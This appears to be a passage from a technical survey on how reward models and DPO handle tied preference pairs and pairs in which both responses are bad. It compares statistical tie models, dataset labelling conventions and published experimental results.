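All the training labels in these experiments recorded only direction, so the experiments don't test any conversion of strength. The method could answer the narrower question of how much weight to give each grade from each source, though Driss and colleagues didn't try this. A developer with four sources and four grades in each could learn 16 weights, one for every combination, and the target dataset would provide the common standard that the sources lack.

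## Ties and responses of equal quality

Most of these methods need a winner for every pair, and many comparisons don't have a clear one. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found that 29.4% of the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset were ties. In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of pairs have identical scores. A developer has to discard such pairs, invent a winner for them, or change the loss.

### What counts as a tie

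Arena records a tie when a user reads both answers and reports no preference. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a request for the height of Mount Everest. One answer gives the height in a sentence, and the other adds the mountain's location, the origin of its name and its popularity with climbers. The user saw no obvious difference between them.

Equal scores are weaker evidence of equal quality. GPT-4 gave 8.5 to each of two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois that differ in word order and in a statement of confidence that only one includes. A widely used version of UltraFeedback still marks one of them as chosen. That choice looks arbitrary, but equal scores on a coarse scale can also hide a real preference, as they often did in HelpSteer2.

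Some near-ties occur because annotators had to choose one response, as with the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs that became more common as Llama 2 improved. Better models probably produce more pairs in which both answers are good, so these near-ties are likely to become more common.

A population can also split evenly without anyone being indifferent. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reprints pairs from HH-RLHF for which the average reward gap across ten reward models was near 0. In one pair, the user wants a running routine and both responses just ask what kind, so hardly anyone would care which they got. In another, the user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several themes and the other is a long reflection on poverty, and readers could disagree firmly about which is better.

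If half of the judges choose each response in the running pair and in the *Oliver Twist* pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is 0 for both. A tie button would separate the two pairs, because judges would mark ties on the running pair but might still vote for each side of the *Oliver Twist* pair. The earlier roast pair might get no ties at all.

### HelpSteer2's zeros

HelpSteer2-Preference has no tie option, yet 22% of its samples have a combined grade of 0. Wang and colleagues exclude these samples because an average near zero indicates low confidence and including them could add noise.

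Most of these pairs have a grade of 0 but come from votes of two to one at the weakest grade, so they are not evenly balanced. If the votes were used as labels instead, the best reward gap for a two-to-one pair would be ln 2, or 0.69.

Excluding the zeros also leaves many equal-quality pairs in the data. For example, two responses may be exactly equal, and each annotator may pick one at random and give it the weakest grade.

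- Three annotators split two to one 75% of the time, which makes the pair a zero.
- Four annotators produce a zero only if they split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time.
- Five annotators never produce a zero, because at least three of them agree and the procedure keeps the three closest labels.

In the remaining cases, three labels match and the pair enters training as "slightly better", with an arbitrary winner. Asking more people makes this outcome more likely, when it should make it less likely.

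### What each treatment does to the gap

If a developer drops a tied pair, only other pairs determine the gap between the two responses' rewards. If the developer records a winner instead, training with the plain loss keeps widening that gap. Llama 2's margin of 0 for its lowest preference grade has the same effect, because it leaves the plain loss unchanged.

If the winner of each tied pair is chosen at random, the effects on the reward model cancel on average over many similar pairs, though each pair still adds noise. In practice the choice often isn't random. For example, HelpSteer2's rule of picking the shorter response would teach a reward model to favour brevity, even though length made no difference in these pairs.

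Giving a tie a soft label of 0.5 has the same average effect as picking the winner at random, but without the noise. Earlier work on Chatbot Arena's rankings similarly counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes.

The table compares these treatments with two models that give ties a probability of their own. A negative pull narrows the gap.

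| Treatment of a tie | Pull at a gap of 0 | At 1 | At 3 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Set by other pairs |
| Record A as the winner, margin of 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | No limit |
| Random winner, average effect | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Target of 0.5 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.37 | 0 |

### Giving ties their own probability

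Rao and Kupper proposed their model in 1967. It is the ordered-logit model with three levels: a judge declares a tie when the perceived gap lies between −ln θ and ln θ, where θ is at least 1. The chance that the perceived gap exceeds ln θ is

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − ln θ) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + θ),

and the chance that it is below −ln θ is

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − ln θ) = 1 / (1 + θe^Δ).

Subtracting both from 1 leaves

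P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^Δ / [(e^Δ + θ)(1 + θe^Δ)].

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. The tie probability is highest when the two responses have equal rewards, where it is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

Davidson started from two different requirements in 1970. Among judges who do choose, the odds of A over B should be e^Δ, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

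P(tie) = ν √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)).

The first requirement makes P(A wins) equal to e^Δ P(B wins), so P(tie) is νe^(Δ/2) P(B wins). The three probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

P(A wins) = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ + νe^(Δ/2)),

P(tie) = νe^(Δ/2) / (1 + e^Δ + νe^(Δ/2)).

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models give a one-in-three chance of a tie between responses of equal quality, but their tie probabilities diverge as the difference in quality grows.

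| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At large gaps, Rao-Kupper's tie probability shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δ) and Davidson's only in proportion to e^(−Δ/2). A tie between responses with very different scores is therefore more surprising under Rao-Kupper, and it narrows the gap more forcefully. (Some papers write 2ν where the formula here has ν, so their ν = 1 gives a tie probability of one half.)

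Both tie losses are simply related to methods already described. Rao-Kupper's tie probability equals (θ² − 1) times the product of the two win probabilities, so its tie loss is the loss for A winning plus the loss for B winning, apart from a constant. A developer can therefore add a tie by putting the pair in the training batch twice, with each response as the winner once. As ν approaches 0, Davidson's tie loss approaches the loss for a target of 0.5, again apart from a constant.

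A single θ or ν still gives all equally matched pairs the same tie probability. The running pair and the roast pair both have a score gap near 0, so it can't predict many ties for the first and none for the second. Ameli and colleagues found a similar misfit when they ranked chatbots on Arena votes. With one tie parameter, both tie models had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Letting the parameter vary by chatbot pair reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. Those parameters don't vary by prompt, but the result suggests that the score gap poorly predicts how often people declare a tie.

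### A constant margin assumes ties

The margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), is the negative logarithm of Rao-Kupper's probability that A wins, with m = ln θ. A constant margin and Rao-Kupper are therefore the same method on pairs with a winner. With a margin, the probabilities that A wins and that B wins sum to less than one, and the remainder is Rao-Kupper's probability of a tie.

One can check whether a margin is plausible from the tie rate it implies. Between equal responses, the implied chance of a tie is (e^m − 1)/(e^m + 1), which is 46% for a margin of 1 and 91% for a margin of 3. If annotators could not choose a tie, a constant margin of 3 fits a model that predicts many ties to data that contains none. Training can fit such data only by widening the reward gaps, because ties are rare when gaps are large. This also explains why margins inflated the best gaps earlier.

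The equivalence requires the same margin for every pair. Llama 2's margins depend on the grade, which is part of the outcome the model should predict, so no single θ describes them. Guo and colleagues suggest combining ties with margins based on score gaps by replacing ln θ in the tie formula with each pair's score gap. This fails on the tied pairs it is meant to handle, because their score gap is 0 and the formula therefore gives the tie a probability of 0 and an infinite loss.

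### How ties affect the other gaps

Suppose judges can declare ties and the true reward gap between two responses is 2. If a developer trains a reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the learned gap depends on how the tied votes were handled and on which statistical model describes the judges' votes.

| Treatment of tied votes | Judges follow Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | Judges follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
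|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Random winner or target of 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.31 |

If judges follow Davidson's model, dropping ties does not distort the estimate of Δ, the reward gap between two responses, because the odds among decisive votes remain e^Δ. If they follow the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response shrinks the gap under both models. Neither method changes which response ranks higher, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect these errors.

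Liu, Ge and Zhu derive how much the gap shrinks when ties under the Rao-Kupper model are assigned random winners. The shrinkage is never more than ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. They call it a bias, which is fair if the developer wants Rao-Kupper's gap. But the 1.83 in the table is the right value for predicting forced choices, since it is exactly the log-odds that a judge will choose A when ties aren't allowed, assuming that indifferent judges pick at random.

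They also propose a correction for datasets without ties, but as published it seems to have the wrong sign. With θ = 5 and a true gap of 2, a model trained with the plain loss learns a gap of 1.30. The described procedure subtracts the bias, which is negative here, from the current gap before computing the loss. This makes the gap used in the loss larger than the model's own, so training settles at about 0.78, even further from 2. Adding the bias would restore the true gap of 2, and the code may do this despite the published description.

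The corrected loss did better than ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, a 160-million-parameter model ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with θ = 5, against 53.3% for ordinary DPO. The published accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 240 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 3 points. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons when one language model judged them and 53.7% when another did. If the code matches the description, narrower gaps produced these gains.

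### When every training pair is a tie

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human-labelled ties, so they used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as equal and Qwen labelled 3,553. Both shares are far below Arena's 29.4%, which is a reason to doubt that the models' labels match human judgments of ties.

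The researchers then trained on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using θ = 5. The tie-aware version of DPO beat the ordinary one more often as the share of ties increased, and its lead was clearest when all the training pairs were ties.

That last result arises because DPO measures reward relative to the starting model. Every gap therefore starts at 0, where the Rao-Kupper tie loss has zero gradient. A tie-aware model trained only on ties never changes, so the test compares the untrained starting model with one trained on nearly arbitrary winners. It shows that training on such winners does harm, but gives no evidence that a language model learned anything from the ties.

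An ordinary reward model doesn't start with every reward gap at 0, so ties would affect it from the first step. Liu, Ge and Zhu trained small reward models only in a simulation with known rewards. On average, the Rao-Kupper loss brought the learned gaps 0.02 to 0.04 closer to the true gaps than the plain loss did.

### Translation and summarization

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added both tie models to DPO, choosing parameters that give equal responses a 50% chance of a tie. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. For ordinary DPO, they recorded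 the higher-scoring version in the tied pair as the winner.

Their summarization data had no quality scores, so they first trained a model with DPO on all the data, then labelled the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

In two translation tasks and one summarization task, adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered performance at almost every distance from the starting model. The tie-aware versions of DPO matched the performance of ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the starting model.

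The reward gaps on new Chinese-to-English translations show what changed. The figures are for the weakest penalty on drifting from the starting model.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
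| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Without ties in training, the model often gave one of two near-identical translations a much higher reward than the other. Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrank all the reward gaps by roughly the same factor, so tied pairs were no easier to tell from clear ones. The tie-aware losses shrank the gaps on tied pairs much more than on clear pairs, which is the most direct evidence that modeling ties explicitly does more than rescale the rewards.

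In a test with equal numbers of clear and tied pairs, Rao-Kupper training raised accuracy on ties from 33% to 72% but lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87% to 75%. Real data would be harder, because the clear pairs in this test were the best and worst of 32 translations, which differ far more than a typical pair of responses.

In the published version, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the tie-aware methods also improved on DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. These experiments defined ties differently. According to slides by Chen, the translation ties were pairs that different metrics ranked in opposite orders. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a tie was a random pair of solutions to a problem the model had answered correctly all eight times. Both solutions are correct, though a reader might still find one clearer.

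### TODO's experiments with UltraFeedback and Arena

Guo and colleagues also use Rao-Kupper in DPO, writing α for ln θ. They built training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which ties (pairs with equal scores) made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Because the total was fixed, each tie replaced a clear preference. A developer who already has ties and would otherwise discard them faces an easier decision, because keeping them doesn't require giving up any clear preferences.

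The table gives scores on MT-Bench.

| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO leads in seven of the eight comparisons, but the table gives little support for using ties. Mistral scored highest with no ties in the data, and its score fell each time the share of ties rose. When the data has no ties, TODO is DPO with a constant margin, so its lead in the first row must come from the margin or from chance.

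A second experiment with Mistral compares UltraFeedback with human votes from Arena, using accuracy on test pairs that have a winner.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| TODO | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

Ties raised TODO's accuracy on Arena, where people declared them, and lowered it on UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. This is what one would expect if declared ties are more informative. However, Guo and colleagues give their setting as α = 0.5, and these accuracy results match the ones they list elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, accuracy on Arena rises only from 77.5% to 77.9%. With 1,500 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so even the larger gain at α = 0.1 could be due to chance.

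The small values of α also make it hard to interpret TODO as a model of ties. At α = 0.1, the probability of a tie never exceeds 5%, although 17% or 20% of the training pairs were ties. When α is below ln 2 (about 0.69), a tie is never the most likely of the three outcomes, so the trained model would never predict one. At the larger value of α = 0.8, training on UltraFeedback diverged without ties but not when 20% of the pairs were ties. This fits the idea that ties keep the gaps small, although at α = 1.2 training on Arena diverged both with and without ties.

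### Whether to keep ties

The usual argument for dropping ties is that their labels are mostly noise. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses, and according to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2, another language model, kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The experiments support dropping ties if the loss has no outcome for a tie, since adding them to ordinary DPO usually made its results worse.

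A tie is one of the few labels that pull the reward gap between two responses back towards zero, and it shows which differences don't matter. The two Everest answers differ greatly in length, so a tie between them trains a reward model to give the extra paragraph no credit on that question. But if the user voted carelessly or thought both answers were bad, the model learns to ignore a difference that may matter.

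How much to trust a tie should therefore depend on how it arose. Declared ties are the best candidates for a loss with its own tie probability. Equal judge scores should get less weight, because in many of these pairs one response is actually preferred. HelpSteer2's zeros would be more informative as votes, with a target of two thirds for the response that two annotators preferred. If judges split evenly but none declared a tie, a target of 0.5 represents their votes accurately, unlike a tie loss.

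Some pooled datasets let annotators mark ties and others don't. The Rao-Kupper model can be applied to both. Where ties were allowed, the loss can use the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie. Where they weren't, the probability of choosing A is P(A wins) plus half of P(tie), assuming indifferent annotators choose at random. Both formulas use the same reward gap, so a tie option in one dataset wouldn't by itself change the scale of the rewards. None of these experiments tested this approach, and the assumption would fail if indifferent annotators followed a rule such as "pick the shorter one".

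### RewardBench 2's ties test

Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize a reward model for scoring two equally good answers very differently, but the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025) does. Its prompts have several correct answers as well as incorrect ones, whereas in the other five subsets a reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four.

The score for this subset combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number below 10. If the answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 score between 3.5 and 5.0, and the answers 4 and 9 score 1 and 0, the reward model meets both conditions. If the score for the answer 7 rises to 9, the model still meets the first condition but fails the second, because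 the spread among correct answers is now 5.5, which is larger than their margin over the incorrect ones.

The test is meant to ensure that reinforcement learning gives more reward for becoming correct than for settling on one favourite correct answer. But a reward model can pass without scoring correct answers equally. If the scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring primes differ by 1.5 and the penalty strength β is 1, the best language model would still multiply the odds of the highest-scoring prime against the lowest-scoring one by about 4.5. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the result, because the test compares two gaps from the same model. It can therefore detect a gap that is too large relative to the other, but not rewards that are too large overall.

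*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes it because it uses a different protocol. In the second paper, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, and a shared top score counts as an error. Counting ties as errors is reasonable when only one response is correct, but it gives a judge no credit for recognizing equal quality. The Ties subset makes up a sixth of the full RewardBench 2 average, so results that exclude it aren't comparable with results that include it.

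## Pairs in which both responses are bad

Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take, and a language model gives two answers with dangerously high doses. Both answers are unacceptable, whether a judge rates them as equal or prefers the one that also suggests asking a pharmacist.

A "both bad" label describes the quality of the two responses, not the difference between them, so it isn't a kind of tie. It can be recorded with or without a preference. On Chatbot Arena, a voter who clicks "both are bad" can't also pick a winner. In Llama 2's safety data, Meta's annotators always picked a winner, and Meta also recorded which responses were safe.

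Pairs in which both responses are bad are common. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyse 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of them and a tie in 18.7%.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss leaves out

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair. Suppose a reward model scores two excellent answers to one prompt 5 and 4, and two terrible answers to another prompt −4 and −5. Both gaps are 1, so the model gives the better answer in each pair a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31 if it does. The loss would be the same if the terrible answers scored 5 and 4 and the excellent ones −4 and −5.

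A trained reward model may still learn something about absolute quality, because the same network scores responses to every prompt, and faults that make responses lose comparisons on many prompts tend to lower scores on other prompts too. When Meta asked people to rate individual answers on a seven-point scale, the average score from Llama 2's reward models rose with the rating. But the loss doesn't determine the score at which answers become acceptable.

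Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring candidate even if every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025) report in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-n chose an unacceptable response more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with 1. An accurate reward model wouldn't cause this increase, because the best of 32 candidates is at least as good as the first. The increase presumably comes from bad candidates that the reward model overrates, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

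### Discarding the pair

HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators choose "Neither response is valid", which the dataset codes as −100, when both responses were so bad that looking for a winner would be pointless. Wang and colleagues excluded these labels from training. Fewer than 10% of samples had under three useful labels, because annotators either chose this option or skipped the task.

The code −100 flags a pair in which both responses are bad and does not measure preference strength. Averaging it with labels of 1 and 2 gives about −32, which looks like a very strong preference for response 1, even though both annotators who chose a winner preferred response 2.

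Excluding individual "both invalid" labels can also hide disagreement about the absolute quality of the responses. If two of five annotators find both responses invalid and the other three call response 2 better, the three remaining labels agree, and the pair enters training with response 2 labeled "better".

HelpSteer2's annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response, so a regression reward model can still learn that both responses in a pair are poor when the comparison between them is dropped. Later training on comparisons can shift the scale, though, as it did in Wang and colleagues' final reward model, whose scores went far outside the ratings' range of 0 to 4.

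### Keeping the less bad response as the winner

Both responses were unsafe in 35% of Llama 2's safety pairs. Both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred response was safe in 18%. Meta left out pairs in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

The winners of the both-unsafe pairs weren't entirely arbitrary. A safety reward model trained only on comparisons agreed with the annotator on 59.5% of them and on 56.0% of the both-safe pairs. Unpredictable winners would therefore be a stronger reason to discard the both-safe pairs than the both-unsafe ones.

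Choosing the better of two unsafe responses doesn't teach the reward model that both are unacceptable. If an annotator prefers bomb-making instructions that omit a step to the complete instructions, training raises the score of the incomplete version relative to the complete one. The reward model has to learn from other pairs that a refusal is better than either.

### Recording a tie

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives Arena's label for these pairs as "Tie (both bad)", which makes it easy to merge them with ordinary ties. If they are merged, a tie loss would treat two terrible answers the same as two excellent ones.

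Treating a both-bad vote as a tie assumes that the answers are equally bad, which the voter hasn't said. In Chen and colleagues' model of the vote, each voter has a threshold and rejects both answers if the better one falls below it. With a threshold of 5, answers of quality 4 and 1 are both rejected, even though one is much better. Training on that vote as a tie would push the gap between their rewards towards 0.

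Votes on Arena suggest that a "both are bad" label can hide a preference. Chen and colleagues followed 2,231 pairs of chatbots whose versions didn't change. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties barely changed. On balance, the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, so many of the people who cast them probably still had a preference.

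### Labelling each response

Meta added an auxiliary safety loss to Llama 2's safety reward model to teach it which responses were unsafe. The table compares the model with and without this loss.

| Measure | Comparisons only | With auxiliary safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, only the chosen response safe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
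| Unsafe responses with a score below 0 | 73.0 | 90.4 |

The last row shows recall, the share of unsafe responses that the model flags. Recall rose by 17.4 points, while accuracy on pairs with two unsafe responses rose by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

A standard classification loss would produce this pattern. It adds −log σ(r) for a safe response with score r and −log σ(−r) for an unsafe one. For two unsafe responses scoring 5 and 4, the gradients with respect to the scores are 0.99 and 0.98, so both scores fall at almost the same rate and the gap between them hardly changes. Both responses have the same label, so the labels don't indicate which is less bad.

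The auxiliary loss may have raised recall mostly by moving the zero point, rather than by separating safe from unsafe responses better. Training on comparisons doesn't determine where zero lies, so subtracting a constant from every score of the comparison-only model would also have raised its recall, without changing any rankings. The published comparison of the two models doesn't include the share of safe responses that each wrongly flags, which would show which of these happened.

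*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes the separate grades in Apple's reward models as regularization. These grades can also show that both answers in a pair are untruthful, but they don't set the zero point of the reward itself.

### Giving rejection a score of zero

Rho and Lee let the judge reject both responses and give that option a fixed score of 0. If the responses score a and b, the probabilities are

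P(A wins) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b),

P(both rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b).

The formula for B is the same as for A with a and b exchanged. This is Chen and colleagues' threshold model with random error added to the two responses and the threshold. A judge who sees a response alone has a 50% chance of accepting it if its score is 0, and a higher chance if its score is positive.

Frick and colleagues use the same probability of rejection in their *grounded Rao-Kupper model*, but also allow ties. A parameter λ of at least 1 controls how common ties are, much like θ in the ordinary Rao-Kupper model:

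P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + λe^b + 1),

P(B wins) = e^b / (e^b + λe^a + 1),

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b).

The probability of a tie is whatever remains. The table uses λ = 2 and three pairs that all have a gap of 1.

| Scores | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 57% | 15% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 43% | 12% | 14% | 31% |
| −4 and −5 | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 98% |

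A both-bad label distinguishes two terrible responses from two excellent ones. When a voter chooses it, training lowers the responses' scores, a and b, with gradients of size e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b) and e^b / (1 + e^a + e^b). For scores of 5 and 4, the gradients are 0.73 and 0.27. For scores of −4 and −5, they are 0.02 and 0.01, so a both-bad vote hardly affects a pair that the model already scores as bad.

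The rejection formula becomes less plausible when the responses are similar. If a response scores 0, the judge should reject it half of the time. For two identical copies, the formula predicts that the judge rejects both only a third of the time, and for 32 copies that the judge rejects them all only 3% of the time, because it gives every copy its own random error. Rho and Lee acknowledge that closely related responses would need a richer model.

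The zero point also depends on keeping the natural proportion of both-bad votes in the data, which Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing. If a developer keeps every vote for a winner but only half of the both-bad votes, every score rises by ln 2, or 0.69. A response that should score −0.5 then scores 0.19 and appears acceptable. The gaps between scores don't change, so the error wouldn't show up in ranking accuracy.

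### Results with a fixed zero

Frick and colleagues used up to 1.5 million Arena votes to train a language model that predicts a score for each of 130 chatbots from the prompt alone. Because it scores chatbots instead of responses, it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but the same formula would work with a reward model's scores in place of a and b.

They then used the grounded model to send each user's prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. Their best router scored 1,389 on Arena, compared with 1,364 for the best single chatbot available to it. That lead corresponds to winning about 54% of decisive votes. All the deployed routers used the grounded model, so the result doesn't show how much the both-bad votes contributed.

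Because the zero is fixed, Frick and colleagues can also estimate reliability, the chance that an answer meets a voter's minimum standard. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and its larger o1 model had about the same estimated reliability on suspenseful horror stories, but their estimates differed on arithmetic. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores can show which model people prefer on each topic, but not whether either usually gives an acceptable answer.

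Rho and Lee tested their reward model by generating film reviews with a desired sentiment. Their method samples a small batch, stops if the best response clears a threshold, and otherwise tries another batch. One setting returned no answer if nothing cleared the threshold, and it reduced unacceptable selections by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n. Another setting, tuned for speed, made generation 22% faster. Part of the 70% reduction comes from being allowed to return nothing, but a developer needs an absolute score to know when to do that. Film-review sentiment is a much simpler target than the quality of a general assistant's answers.

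A fixed zero can also make use of data like Llama 2's, which records both a winner and the safety of each response. If A beats B but both are unsafe, the full order is rejection, then A, then B. The probability of that order is

[1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)] × [e^a / (e^a + e^b)].

Training on the first factor lowers both scores, and the second factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. If A is safe and B isn't, the order is A, rejection, B. This extension follows from the same choice model, but neither Rho and Lee nor Frick and colleagues tested it.

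### Good, normal and bad levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, in which a language model reads the prompt and response and assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9. The reward is the average of these scores, weighted by probability. Training on a comparison maximises the probability that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

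Training on comparisons alone would still push the winner's score in a both-bad pair towards 9. The researchers therefore add a quality level for each response: bad for scores of 1 to 3, normal for 4 to 6, and good for 7 to 9. For a both-bad pair, training maximises the probability that both scores are between 1 and 3 and that the chosen response scores higher. The chosen and rejected responses must therefore score 2 and 1, 3 and 1, or 3 and 2, respectively.

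If the model initially assigns equal probability to all nine scores for both responses, the chosen response scores higher in 36 of the 81 combinations, or 44%. The both-bad target covers only 3 of the 81, or 3.7%. Training on this target therefore moves both responses into the bad range while keeping the less bad one ahead. The full method, called Region Flooding Tuning, includes a "flooding" step that widens the target for pairs whose responses have different levels, so that training still pushes their scores further apart.

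Adding the levels had mixed effects on ranking accuracy. The table shows two of the four benchmarks. PPE Correctness tests whether a reward model scores verifiably correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

| Model size | PPE Correctness, no levels | With levels | RewardBench, no levels | With levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 61.3 | 62.4 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| 14B | 64.3 | 65.6 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| 32B | 66.1 | 67.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
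| 72B | 64.3 | 66.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

The researchers suspect noisy labels, because AI assigned coarse levels to the general data and people made only simple corrections. The noise would matter less where answers are clearly right or wrong.

There is stronger evidence that the levels improve absolute scoring. They cut the 32B model's average calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2% on RewardBench responses with checked quality levels. In another test, the model scored most high-quality answers between 7 and 9 and most poor ones between 1 and 3. Experts chose the 100 answers of each kind as clear examples, so this test doesn't show how well the model handles borderline cases.

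A role-playing test comes closer to the problem of choosing among bad responses. It had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each, and choosing at random gave a response above the bad level 31.3% of the time. After training on role-playing and general data, a 7B model with levels chose such a response for 59.3% of questions, compared with 56.1% without levels and 54.3% for a Bradley-Terry model. The best of the three still chose a bad response for about 41% of questions, but the results don't show how many of those questions had only bad responses.

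### Whether to keep both-bad pairs

The case for discarding these pairs is that their winners can be arbitrary. If two answers to a mathematics problem are both nonsense, the annotator may pick the shorter or more confident one, and the reward model learns a preference unrelated to mathematics. The Bradley-Terry loss gives this pair as much influence as a pair of good answers with the same reward gap.

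The case for keeping both-bad pairs is that a language model may produce only bad responses to a hard prompt, especially early in training. Reinforcement learning then depends on the reward model rewarding partial progress, for example by scoring a proof with one wrong step above a proof with five. Removing both-bad pairs probably removes many comparisons on hard prompts, so the reward model is trained less on ranking bad responses to the prompts where this matters most.

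*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares good and bad pairs, but for training a language model with DPO. Each training set had 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the two responses in each pair had identical scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3 8B had a raw win rate of 7.6% after training on the bad pairs and 6.3% after training on the good pairs. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 1.9% and 2.4%. The differences are small and conflicting, and the equal scores make the winners in both training sets doubtful, so these results are weak evidence on whether to keep both-bad pairs that have a real winner.

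How best to use a both-bad pair depends on what the annotator recorded. If the annotator clearly preferred one of the two bad answers, both the preference and the judgment that the answers are bad are worth keeping. If the annotator declined to choose, labeling a winner or a tie adds information the annotator didn't give. A loss with a rejection option can then use just the judgment that both answers are bad, but with a plain Bradley-Terry loss it is better to discard the pair.

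### Does "bad" mean the same thing in every dataset?

Pooling both-bad labels raises the same problem as pooling preference grades, because sources set the bar in different places.

| Source | What counts as bad | Is there also a winner? |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | So bad that choosing a winner is pointless | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Anything the voter finds unacceptable | No |
| Llama 2 safety data | Unsafe under Meta's guidelines | Yes |
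| Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model | The lowest of three quality levels | Yes |

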